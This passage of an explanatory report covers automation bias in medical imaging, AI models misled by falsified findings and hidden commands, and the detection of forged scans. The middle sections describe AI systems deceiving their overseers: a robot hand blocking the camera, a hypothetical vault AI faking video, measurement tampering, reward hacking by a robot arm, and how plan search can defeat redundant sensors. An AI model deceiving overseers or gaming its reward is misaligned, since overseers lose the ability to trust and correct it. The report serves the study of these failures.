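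The cancers the AI missed therefore seem to have misled these readers more than its false alarms did. Eye-tracking gave some support for this. When the AI had missed the cancer, the readers' eyes settled on 0.44 points per second, down from 0.47 without AI. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that Taib's team interprets this as less searching. However, the change is small compared with the fall in sensitivity.

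Another possible explanation is that readers simply recalled fewer women in the second round, which would make them both miss more cancers and clear more healthy cases. Everyone read without AI first, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the AI from the effect of a second reading. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* also lists 28 wrong AI results among the 60, far more than a screening clinic should expect.

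False alarms misled less experienced readers in a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 scans, with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked a harmless vessel as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

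Doctors don't automatically trust AI more than a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of deciding correctly when a wrong first opinion came from AI rather than a person. They also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly found.

Even a radiologist who reads the image correctly may act on wrong AI advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* measured trainee doctors' BI-RADS ratings and treatment decisions separately in a simulation. In 19.4% of the cases that trainees rated correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI.

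### Agreeing with the AI and being misled by it

Several studies measure how often experts agree with an AI when it is wrong. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers agreed with the AI in 70% of its misses and 76% of its false alarms. But some readers might have made the same mistakes without the AI, since cases that are hard for software are often hard for people too.

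In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI help, and the AI was wrong in 120 of them. The final diagnosis matched the AI's error in 93 of the 120, or 77.5%. In 81 of those 93, however, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. Only the other 12, or 10% of the 120, had changed from correct to incorrect.

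The wrong advice affected more than 10% of the diagnoses by people who knew the answer. Since 81 diagnoses were already wrong, at most 39 could have been right without the AI, so the wrong advice overturned at least 30% of the correct ones. Across all 5,264 diagnoses, however, the AI did far more good than harm, correcting 477 wrong ones.

### Reading before seeing the AI's opinion

As a safeguard, Bernstein, a researcher interviewed by AJMC (2026), suggests that radiologists read each image once without AI and then again with it. The first reading gives them a judgement to compare with the AI's advice, but they may still abandon that judgement.

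In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 pieces of tissue, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Wrong advice overturned a previously correct estimate about 7% of the time. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger but not more frequent.

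Researchers often describe such shifts with the weight of advice:

weight = (F − I) / (A − I)

Here, I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. If a pathologist first estimates 30%, the AI estimates 70% and the pathologist settles on 50%, the weight is 20/40, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own, though more experienced experts relied on it less.

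The 7% is much lower than the failure rates in Dratsch's experiment, but reading first may not be the reason, because the tasks and the definitions of error differ. After the two-week gap, the experts also had no fresh judgement to defend. An experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* is designed to isolate the effect of the order. The investigators secretly shifted 30% of an AI's breast ratings by one category and showed the advice to the same radiologists before their own decision in one phase and after it in another. They treat following early advice and giving up a correct first reading as separate kinds of bias.

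Software can also withhold its advice when its confidence is low. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians judging cases the AI got wrong were 63% accurate alone, 53% with its advice and 62% when the software withheld some of that advice. According to the study's full title, false negatives increased, so the method did not remove the danger of missed disease. It may also do little against an attacker, because many attacks increase the model's confidence in the wrong answer.

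### Why a convincing explanation proves little

Some AI products show a heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the model's answer. An attacker can change the heatmap as well as the answer, and a radiologist might reasonably trust a report of pneumonia more if the colour falls on a cloudy area of lung.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame*. They looked for a barely altered image x′ that would minimise this sum:

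‖h(x′) − t‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

The function h gives the heatmap, t is the heatmap the attacker wants, g gives the model's output, and γ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term moves the heatmap towards t, and the second keeps the output close to its value for the original image x. With ordinary photographs, the researchers could make one picture's heatmap look like an unrelated picture's without changing the model's answer.

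This is possible because many heatmaps depend on the model's gradient, which can change sharply even where the output hardly changes. For example, the graph of f(x) = x + 0.001 sin(1000x) looks like a straight line because it stays within 0.001 of x. But its slope is 1 + cos(1000x), which falls from 2 to 0 when x moves by only about 0.003. A neural network has similar ripples in thousands of dimensions, so a small change to the image can produce a different pattern of slopes. Dombrowski and colleagues found that smoothing the network's calculations made the heatmaps harder to manipulate.

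They kept the model's answer fixed, but the calculation doesn't require that answer to be correct. An attacker could replace the second term with one that favours a wrong diagnosis and choose a heatmap that makes the diagnosis look reasonable. If the attacker didn't control the heatmap, it might reveal a background perturbation, like those of Ghosh and colleagues, by highlighting an empty corner of the image. So although a strange heatmap is a useful warning, a sensible one is weak evidence that nobody has manipulated the advice.

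Explanations may not help much even when nobody has tampered with them. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which clinicians were 61.7% accurate with advice from a deliberately biased AI and 63.9% accurate when the advice came with explanations, a difference that was not statistically significant.

A false written finding can also lead an AI model to abandon a correct answer. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) asked four Claude models yes-or-no questions about 20 radiology images, then gave each model a false finding, either through an image analysis tool or in a sentence attributed to a radiologist. Claude Opus 5 abandoned 1 of its 13 correct answers after the tool's result and 10 of 13 after the sentence. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, abandoned most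 of its correct answers in both cases.

The models hardly ever mentioned that the false finding conflicted with the image, and they usually cited the image as the reason for their new, wrong answer. In one case, Opus 5 first described the normal domed shape of the diaphragm and then, after receiving the false finding, reported that this shape was missing. If a hospital used such a model to summarise another program's results, the radiologist could receive a corrupted result that looked like an independent observation.

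The pilot was small, and the two kinds of false finding differed in more than their source, because a model received the tool's result only if it called the tool. Roy and colleagues therefore do not attribute the difference to the word "radiologist" alone.

### What multiplying the two rates would assume

None of these studies gave experts answers from a model under attack. The advice in the reliance experiments came from ordinary AI errors, simulated systems or ratings the researchers had changed by hand. Multiplying a rate from each step gives an estimate of the combined risk that depends heavily on which rates one chooses.

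In Clusmann's tests, hidden commands raised GPT-4o's miss rate by 70 percentage points. The table shows this increase multiplied by three measures of how experts respond to wrong advice.

| Measure of the experts' response | Rate | Multiplied by 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Pathologists' final diagnosis matched the AI's error | 77.5% | 54% |
| Extra cancers that mammogram readers missed when the AI missed them | 32% | 22% |
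| Pathologists' correct diagnosis became wrong, as a share of all AI errors | 10% | 7% |

The first row counts mistakes that the pathologists would have made anyway. All three rows combine a chatbot's reading of liver scans with experts' use of different software on different images, which assumes that neither the task nor the software affects the results.

Multiplying also assumes that the cases where an attack works are no easier or harder for the expert than the rest. Suppose half of all tumours are obvious and half are faint, and wrong advice makes radiologists miss 60% of the faint ones and none of the obvious ones, an average of 30%. If an attack works on 90% of faint tumours and 10% of obvious ones, it succeeds half the time, so multiplying the averages suggests that it makes radiologists miss 15% of all tumours. The true figure is half of 90% × 60%, or 27%. If the attack instead worked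 on 10% of faint tumours and 90% of obvious ones, the averages would be the same but the true figure would be 3%.

Ordinary AI errors probably occur more often on difficult images, but an attacker can choose an obvious tumour, which a radiologist is more likely to notice without help. However, radiologists may trust a hospital's AI more than the systems in these experiments, which were wrong in 30% of Dratsch's main set and nearly half of Taib's cases. A direct test would give radiologists an attacked model's actual answers, mixed with mostly correct advice, and compare their diagnoses with those they make alone.

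## AI systems that mislead the camera their overseers watch

An AI system can produce misleading pictures even when nobody has attacked it. This can happen when people train the system by rewarding behaviour that looks right on a screen, because the training then also favours behaviour that looks right but fails at the task.

### The robot hand

In June 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind described a method for training AI systems on people's approval. In one test, they wanted a simulated robot to grasp an object. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot instead learned to hold its hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's position. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) attributes this to people watching from a single viewpoint.

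The training repeated three steps:

1. A person watched two short clips of the robot and chose the one that came closer to the goal.
2. The software looked for a reward function, a formula for scoring behaviour, that best explained the person's choices so far.
3. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, adjusted the robot's behaviour to earn a higher score.

None of these steps checked whether the hand was touching the object. People judged a flat picture, in which a hand in front of an object can look like a hand around it. The robot could learn to put its hand there without knowing that there was a camera. Once its early, random movements had put the hand in that position, people approved, the reward function gave similar clips high scores, and training made the movement more common.

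In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) report that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the systems' interactions with their environments. The reward function scored the rest, so it could repeat one person's mistake many times.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that a person who sees two clips, o and o′, prefers the first with this probability:

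P(o preferred to o′) = σ(β[V(o) − V(o′)])

V(o) is how good the person expects the outcome to be, judging only from the clip. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and β measures how consistently the person picks the better-looking clip. Two clips that look the same have the same V, even if the real outcomes differ. Training on these choices therefore maximises the average of V instead of the true value of the outcome.

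For example, suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and a failure 0, and viewers who see an apparent grasp think it is 90% likely to be real. A real grasp and a hand that only blocks the view then both score 0.9. If the robot manages a real grasp in 20% of attempts but can block the view in 95%, trying to grasp scores 0.18 on average and blocking the view scores about 0.86. Training therefore favours blocking the view, although its true value is 0.

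Lang and colleagues call this kind of result deceptive inflation. In their example, a software assistant hides the error messages from a failed installation, so a user may think the installation succeeded. Viewers who knew exactly how the system behaved and reasoned perfectly would discount the misleading clips, and the gap between apparent and true value would disappear, but the researchers consider this assumption about viewers unrealistic.

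OpenAI fixed the robot's behaviour by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. A hand in front of the object no longer looked like a grasp, so people stopped approving it. The fix was easy because someone had noticed and understood the trick.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical case in which people might not notice that a camera's footage is misleading. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system's predictor takes a possible plan and predicts what the vault's camera would show. The system searches through many plans and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

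Some of these plans are too complicated for a person to follow. One might keep thieves out, while another might let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show a picture of it. If the two videos look the same, people will approve both plans.

But the predictor has to account for the tampering to predict the second video correctly. Christiano, Cotra and Xu call such information latent knowledge, because the predictor uses it without showing it on camera. They propose adding a reporter, a second output that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The difficulty is training it to answer truthfully.

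"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes two reporters that the training might produce. A direct translator puts the predictor's information about the vault into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and reports that.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Human's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | Diamond | Safe | Safe | Safe |
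| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty stand | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | Diamond | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

Training compares the reporter's answers with the human labels. If the examples include only the first two situations, both reporters get a perfect score, so training doesn't favour the direct translator. If the examples also include the third, where the human label is wrong, training penalises the direct translator for its truthful answer.

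To produce better labels, a person could plan the tampering, try to fool other people and then label the example correctly. These labels would rule out a reporter that copies an ordinary viewer's mistakes, but not one that simulates a very thorough human who checks for every trick a person could devise. Such a reporter would fail only when the AI used a trick that no person understood, such as an unknown physical effect that corrupts a computer's memory.

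The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal that uses pairs of situations with identical videos. The diamond is safe in one, and a thief has stolen it in the other. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so the proposal would reward reporters that respond to what is actually happening. But a reporter could respond to the hidden difference without describing it truthfully.

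Christiano, Cotra and Xu think it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would also answer hard ones honestly, since translating what the predictor has already inferred may be the simplest way to answer them. They do not show that ordinary training would produce a human simulator, but they want a method that works even in the worst case.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved part of this argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it gives what the system considers most probable. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every system that scores perfectly in training will copy the evaluator instead of being honest. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make one in some situation outside it, training may still produce a system that copies the evaluator.

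The second theorem shows that training does not guarantee honesty if it is based only on behaviour and does not favour some equally capable systems over others. The theorem does not give the probability of dishonesty, and it might not apply to a method that examined a model's internal workings or made honest answers easier to learn.

### Testing for measurement tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents an early practical test. Measurement tampering means manipulating several measurements so that a failed task looks successful. The test's four tasks use text and computer code instead of cameras.

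| Task | Measurements | How all of them can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Does a program leave a "diamond" in a virtual vault? | The vault's shine, hardness and printed description | The program removes the diamond and leaves a decoy or changes the measuring functions |
| Will an AI in a story reach its profit target? | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a phone call and the transactions | The AI plans to forge the website and records |
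| Does a text meet a condition that triggers three edits? | Whether each kind of edit appears | Other conditions trigger similar edits |
| Is a computer program correct? | The results of several tests | The program passes the tests by luck, for instance by doubling a number when it should add two numbers |

The researchers trained language models to predict the measurements, then tried to turn each model into a detector that could tell real successes from false ones. The detector could learn from a trusted set of simple examples in which the measurements were always right. It also had harder examples, some of which involved tampering, but no labels showing which ones. This setup imitates an overseer who understands simple plans but not complicated ones.

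One method uses failed tampering to help detect successful tampering. If a thief fakes one camera's picture but not another's, the pictures disagree. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal values as input, to recognise examples in which the measurements disagreed. They then used it on examples in which all the measurements indicated success, hoping that successful tampering would leave similar traces inside the model.

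This method did best on the stories and beat the simple baselines on the edited texts, though it was far from perfect on both. On the diamond task, four methods beat the baselines, but the paper is inconsistent about how good they were. According to its results section, none came close to a probe trained on the correct answers, while according to its summary table, they did. No method beat the baselines at judging whether programs were correct, perhaps because the models were also poor at predicting the test results.

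The experiment was easier than the real problem because no AI system had an incentive to avoid the detector. The researchers wrote the tampering into the examples or had GPT-4 invent it. They say future work should test AI systems that do have this incentive.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested a related approach in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained language models to answer correctly when a question mentioned certain names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it mentioned others, such as Bob. They then trained a detector on the models' internal values for easy questions with correct answers, and tested whether it could flag unusual values on harder questions.

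The best detector had an average AUC of 0.94 on one model but only 0.79 on another. On the second model's tasks outside arithmetic, average scores were all below 0.8 and many were close to chance. An earlier version of the test used only two names, and detection usually became harder when the researchers added more. Some of the earlier success therefore probably came from recognising a name rather than faulty reasoning.

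### Asking the model what it has worked out

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) gives some reason for hope. It found that probes for true and false statements worked reasonably well on new kinds of questions after limited training. But *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that such probes may detect whether a statement is coherent or likely rather than whether the model believes it.

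Asking a model directly may sometimes be enough to learn what it believes. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) estimated models' beliefs from many of their responses and then asked each model for a single probability. For the best models, that one answer had over 90% of the predictive value of the full estimate. This shows that capable models are fairly consistent. But the researchers inferred the beliefs from the models' outputs, so a human simulator, which always answers as a mistaken human would, could also score well.

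In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge whether a user's answers to simple sums were correct, but often rewarded it for agreeing with wrong answers. Each question came with a label stating how easily the model's evaluator could be swayed. When the researchers later gave the model the label for an evaluator that could not be swayed, it accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. Three of the nine training runs did not produce this improvement.

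The researchers could write accurate labels because they had designed the evaluator's weakness themselves, but people watching the vault would not know which videos had fooled them.

### Robots that open the wrong drawer

One objection to the robot-hand case is that it came from a simple simulation. Dario Amodei, who worked on the project, told The Register that the results were limited to very simple environments (*OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer*, 2017). The robot's overseers also watched it through only one camera, and a few lines on the screen solved the problem.

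Newer experiments have found a similar failure in more realistic robots when an AI model, rather than a person, judges the video. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers. A model called Robometer estimated the probability of success from eight frames of each attempt. After training on these estimates, the arm's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which it failed by opening the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points.

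The researchers then ran the trained systems on a physical arm, with 120 attempts for each kind of training:

| Source of the reward | Opened the right drawer | Opened the wrong drawer and failed |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer's view of the video | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| The simulator's record of what happened | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, with other objects put back | 18.3% | 10.8% |

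Robometer caused this even though it looked accurate. Its overall AUC for separating successes from failures was 0.85, mainly because most failures were obvious. Its AUC was only 0.54, close to guessing, for separating successes from wrong-drawer failures.

The training makes each kind of attempt more or less common according to its score. In simplified form:

new frequency ∝ old frequency × exp(score / λ)

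A smaller λ makes the training push harder towards high scores. Suppose 17% of attempts open the right drawer and score 0.8, 14% open the wrong one and score 0.75, and the rest achieve nothing and score 0.2. With λ = 1, the share that open the right drawer rises to about 25%, and the share that open the wrong one rises to about 20%. Obvious failures become less common, so someone who checked only the success rate would think the training was working.

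For the last row of the table, the researchers redrew the video before scoring it, putting every object that the instruction did not mention back in its original position. Opening the wrong drawer then looked like doing nothing. This is practical in a simulation, where the software has every object's position, but would be harder with ordinary camera footage.

The arm opened the wrong drawer in view of the camera, and a person who knew the instruction could probably have seen the mistake, so the experiment is not an example of a robot blocking the view. It does support the explanation of the robot-hand case, that training rewards whatever the judge mistakes for success.

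Other AI judges make similar mistakes. In an example from *RoboReward* (2026), a Google robotics model gave full marks to an attempt that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel rather than clearly placed on it. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a system that earned more and more reward from an AI judge without completing its assembly task.

### Whether more sensors would solve the problem

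A second camera to the side of the robot hand would have shown the gap between the hand and the object. Each additional independent sensor makes deception harder. If a plan has a 10% chance of fooling each of three independent sensors, it has a 0.1% chance of fooling all three.

It would also have a 27% chance of fooling one or two of the three, so there would be about 270 inconsistent results for every complete deception. Roger and colleagues find this hopeful because a system that learned to tamper by trial and error would probably leave plenty of evidence before it succeeded. Overseers could investigate or use the failures to train a detector.

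The calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently. Three cameras that send their pictures through one computer can fail together, and a good replica of the diamond would fool them all. If 2% of plans exploited a weakness the sensors shared, the chance of fooling all three would be about 2.1% instead of 0.1%. A scale or a chemical test would add more protection than a fourth camera.

The calculation also treats the plan as randomly chosen, but the vault's AI searches for plans that look good. Among 10,000 plans with a 0.1% chance each, about ten would fool every sensor, and the AI might choose one of them if honest plans were harder to carry out. A fourth independent sensor would reduce the ten to one, but a search ten times as large would bring the number back to ten. A system with an accurate predictor could also search before acting, leaving no failed attempts for anyone to find.

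Christiano, Cotra and Xu recommend using many independent sensors but do not want to rely on them. They argue that a sufficiently sophisticated system might defeat this protection, and they consider it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that is supposed to guard it.

For many present-day tasks, though, good measurements may be enough. Roger and colleagues describe an AI that runs a power plant and might resell electricity it has bought instead of generating any, or hack the meters. Overseers could compare the meters with fuel use and the grid operator's records, which the AI would have to falsify separately.

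The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* discusses how to tell a real diamond from a faked picture when several cameras are pointed at it. Roger and colleagues, who draw on this work, suggest looking at why a model expects the measurements to agree. They normally agree because the diamond is there, but after tampering they agree because something has made every camera show a diamond. A detector that could recognise this difference inside the model would not need another sensor, but nobody has shown that this works reliably.

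### Whether the system has to intend to deceive

Another objection is that deliberate deception requires abilities or aims that a system may not have. The robot hand needed no aim to deceive and no concept of a viewer or a false belief. It learned the misleading movement because people approved of it, so "deceptive" here describes the movement's effect on people.

The vault case requires more ability, because the system has to predict how complicated actions will affect the sensors and have enough control over the vault to carry them out. A weak system might never find such a plan. But the system would not have to want to deceive anyone, since a search for actions that produce good-looking videos could find the plan.

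Even an AI system that shares its user's goals might sometimes have a reason to limit what the user sees, as *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) proves for a mathematical model. For example, if a person makes more mistakes when given complete information, an assistant might hide some of it to make the decision easier. The researchers avoid calling this deception, because a person who knew the assistant's policy could still form accurate beliefs. Shared goals would therefore not guarantee a complete camera feed, although they would remove the incentive to make a failure look like a success.

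### Comparison with a compromised scanner

A person watching the vault on camera has much the same problem as a radiologist reading a scan from a compromised scanner. Both see only a picture, and a second viewer would see the same picture. To check it, they need evidence that the suspect system did not produce, such as a scan from another machine or a visit to the vault.

An accurate picture can also mislead. The robot's camera correctly recorded a hand in front of an object, but people misread the depth. A digital signature on that video would have been valid. The same is true if the vault's AI replaces the diamond with a replica. If the AI fakes the camera feed instead, the image itself is false, which is closer to adding a tumour to a CT scan.

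When an AI system is trained on human approval, each misleading image its overseers accept makes similar ones more likely. A radiologist who accepts a false scan may harm the patient, but the mistake does not change the scanner. Even scanners that use AI to reconstruct images usually avoid this feedback, because the AI's training counts invented detail as an error whether or not it looks convincing.

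For the same reason, a new check may stop working if the overseers also use it for training, since the system can learn to pass that check too. Keeping some checks out of training would help. For example, the overseers could inspect the vault in person at unpredictable times, use the results to decide whether to trust the system, and not use them to reward it.

Security measures that keep intruders out of a scanner would also do little here, because the vault's AI needs access to the machinery to do its work. Overseers could still stop it from controlling the cameras or the computer that stores their recordings. That would block the simplest ways of faking the feed, but the AI could still use a replica.

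## Software that detects altered medical images

A radiologist who doubts a scan can request another, but hospitals cannot repeat every scan, so researchers have built software that searches the image itself for signs of alteration. In laboratory tests, the best detectors are right more than 90% of the time, a much higher rate than most radiologists achieved in the earlier experiments. They are less accurate on forgeries made with software that their training data did not cover. Tampering is probably rare, so nearly all of their alarms in a hospital would be false.

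### What detectors look for

Every scan contains noise, a fine grain that depends on the scanner and its settings. An edited patch often has the wrong grain. It may be too smooth, or it may carry the grain of another scan, like the nodules that Mirsky and colleagues pasted in. A detector can isolate the grain by subtracting a smoothed copy of the image, then compare the grain across regions. CT-GAN makes this harder by adding artificial noise to its edits.

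Many image generators build a large image by repeatedly enlarging a small one, which can leave a faint, regular pattern. A Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves from broad to fine, makes these patterns easier to see. *CTForensics* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applied this transform to CT slices. In genuine slices, the waves weakened smoothly from broad to fine, while generated slices showed streaks and uneven fine detail that differed between generators.

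A forgery may also contain anatomy or disease that does not fit together. A panel of doctors listed what to check for *MedForge* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026). A large brain tumour, for instance, should push aside the tissue around it, and a partly collapsed lung should usually raise the diaphragm. Vessels in the retina should narrow steadily without gaps. A late stage of a disease is suspicious if the earlier changes are missing. Doctors can verify these clues themselves, but a small lung nodule may not visibly affect its surroundings, and a forgery that successfully removes disease leaves none to examine.

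### Why camera fingerprints failed on CT

Investigators can often link a photograph to a camera because some spots on every camera's sensor are slightly more sensitive to light than others. In simplified form, the recorded picture is

I = S(1 + K) + noise

A camera's sensor has a fixed pattern of small differences between pixels. Averaging the grain of many photographs from one camera cancels the random noise and leaves this pattern, which acts as a fingerprint. If part of a picture lacks the fingerprint, someone has probably replaced that part.

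Mirsky and colleagues found that one published version of this method did not work on their altered CT scans without modification. A camera pixel corresponds to one spot on the sensor, but a computer calculates each CT pixel from measurements that many detector elements took at many angles. The calculation spreads each element's peculiarities across the image. Mirsky and colleagues attribute the change in the noise to the Radon transform, which relates an image to its projections. They add that tools that look for traces of image compression are also little help, because hospitals usually store scans uncompressed.

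This was a single attempt with a tool made for photographs. *Back-in-Time Diffusion* (Grabovski, Yasur and colleagues, 2024) tested two more such tools on altered scans, and both did poorly. A fingerprint designed for CT might work, since Mirsky and colleagues also cite two studies on identifying CT scanners from their noise.

### Learning only from real scans

A detector trained on known forgeries may miss new kinds, so Grabovski and colleagues trained a diffusion model only on genuine CT and MRI scans. The model treats a suspect image as slightly noisy and removes the supposed noise, and the detector measures how much the image changes. Genuine tissue should change little, because the model has learned what it looks like, while edited tissue should change more. One denoising step usually worked best, since further steps also erased real detail.

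The average AUC was 0.90 for added tumours and 0.96 for removed ones, compared with 0.79 and 0.91 for the best rival that also trained without forgeries. The 0.96 appears to exclude tumours removed by CT-GAN, for which the AUC was only 0.55, close to guessing, because CT-GAN's added noise hid the traces. There were three sets of removals, so even with perfect scores on the other two, the average would have been 0.85. Radiologists also missed nearly all of CT-GAN's removals, even after a warning, so the software fails on the scans where they most need help.

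The method also needs someone to cut out the suspect area first. *HexMIL* (Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that takes the whole CT scan. It divides the scan into slices and patches, learns how much weight to give each one, and combines the weights into a three-dimensional map of the suspect region. Its training scans need to be labelled only as altered or unaltered, without marking the altered area. The team trained it on one generator's forgeries and tested it on others, because they consider poor performance on unfamiliar generators a critical weakness of existing detectors.

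### MedForge

Chen and colleagues collected 30,000 genuine chest X-rays, brain MRI images and retinal photographs, covering 19 diseases and healthy patients. To get convincing edits, they had a Gemini model write an instruction, Google's editor Nano-Banana carry it out, and a Gemini model compare the result with the original. If the edit failed, the model rewrote the instruction, for up to five rounds. The successful instructions then went to ten image editors, which produced 30,000 images with a disease added and 30,000 with one removed. The researchers did not test whether the forgeries would fool radiologists.

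Their detector, built on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, has to mark the suspect region before it gives a verdict. It first outputs the coordinates of a box, then describes the evidence, then calls the image real or forged. In the last stage of training it gained 4 points for a correct verdict and lost 4 for a wrong one. For a correctly identified forgery, it also received a small reward for the box:

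reward = 0.25 / (1 + e^(−10(C − 0.5)))

C is the share of the edited area that the box covers. Covering half of that area earns 0.125 points, and covering all of it earns almost 0.25. A box around the whole image would also earn the full reward, so the researchers measured how tightly the boxes fitted as well. On average, the overlap between the detector's box and the true box was only 32% of the total area the two boxes covered.

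Drawing a box around the suspected region did not make the detector better at judging whether an image had been altered. The full detector was 99.23% accurate, compared with 99.42% for a version that gave only a verdict. The box shows a doctor where to look, although a loosely drawn box may leave a lot of tissue to search.

The table shows how the detector performed when the researchers left some forgeries out of its training. The published accuracy is an average of three scores that all include the same genuine images, which obscures how many forgeries the detector missed. The error rates in the first row come from the researchers' counts, and those in the other rows are estimates calculated from the three scores.

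| Training | Published accuracy | Genuine images flagged | Forgeries missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All editors, both types of edit | 99.23% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| No examples of added disease | 95.93% | 0.6% | 12.6% of additions, 1.1% of removals |
| Four of the ten editors left out | 93.94% | 0.7% | 10.4% |

The last row understates how hard it was to detect forgeries from unfamiliar editors, because the test also included forgeries from the six familiar ones. If the detector caught those as reliably as before, nearly all its misses came from the other four editors, and it missed about a quarter of their forgeries.

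Chen and colleagues also tested the detector on four outside collections, where its accuracy ranged from 90.7% to 99.6%. Two of these collections contained only fakes, so the researchers added genuine X-rays from the same source as their training X-rays. The detector may have recognised the source of those X-rays rather than the absence of editing. It scored highest on a collection that two members of the team had made, apparently with Nano-Banana, one of the editors used in training.

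False alarms were also unevenly spread across image types. Of the 89 genuine images that the detector flagged in the main test, 55 were photographs of healthy retinas, so an eye clinic might see a disproportionate number of false alarms.

The labels "real" and "forged" are reliable because the researchers knew which images they had edited. Other parts of the project relied on AI models. The researchers used Gemini to check whether edits showed the intended disease. They also told Gemini 2.5 Pro where each edit was and had it write the explanations used to train the detector. On 100 forgeries, the detector's own explanations scored 90.2% when rated by Qwen3-VL-Plus, a model from the same family as the detector, and 73.9% when rated by Gemini 3 Pro. Two people trained in annotating medical images gave them 72.7%, which suggests that the Qwen score was too high.

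### MedForensics and CTForensics

*Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (Li, Xing and colleagues, 2025) introduced MedForensics, a collection of 116,000 images, half of them fake. The fakes come from 12 generators and cover ultrasound, endoscopy, tissue slides, MRI, CT and X-ray. They are synthetic images rather than edits of real ones, so a detector can look for traces of generation anywhere in the picture. The paper's detector averaged 91.6% accuracy, ranging from 83.4% on X-rays to 98.9% on ultrasound.

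The detector was trained and tested on images from the same 12 generators. On retinal images from a generator it had not seen, it was 86.6% accurate. The detector compares each new image with a small stored set of real and fake ones, so it could use a few labelled examples from that generator without retraining, which raised its accuracy by 2.1 percentage points.

The researchers also compared the detector with three specialists, who judged 50 real and 50 synthetic images of each type:

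| Images | Specialist | Specialist's accuracy | Detector's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound, MRI, CT and X-ray | Radiologist | 72.3% | 89.8% |
| Tissue slides | Pathologist | 74.1% | 95.8% |
| Endoscopy | Gastroenterologist | 68.5% | 92.0% |

The detector outperformed the specialists by a wide margin, but only one specialist was tested in each field. The images measured 256 by 256 pixels, which may have hidden details that a specialist would normally use. The detector had also trained on thousands of images from the same generators. The last two rows give fractional percentages without explanation, although accuracy on 100 images should be a whole percentage. The researchers may have averaged several rounds.

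CTForensics is a harder test of how well detectors handle unfamiliar generators. It contains 75,990 CT images, and its detector was trained on fakes from a single GAN, then tested on ten generators, nine of them new to it. Accuracy averaged 96.0% but was lower on the two generators that edited real scans, CT-GAN (89.8%) and Stable Diffusion (91.1%). It was lowest on MedSyn (80.8%), which generates CT scans from written descriptions.

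The errors were probably almost all missed fakes, because the genuine slices in every test came from the same collection and the detector made no mistakes on several tests. Half the images in each test were fake, so it would have missed about 20% of CT-GAN's edits and 38% of MedSyn's images. It still gave nearly all of these fakes higher suspicion scores than the genuine slices, so a lower threshold might have caught most of them.

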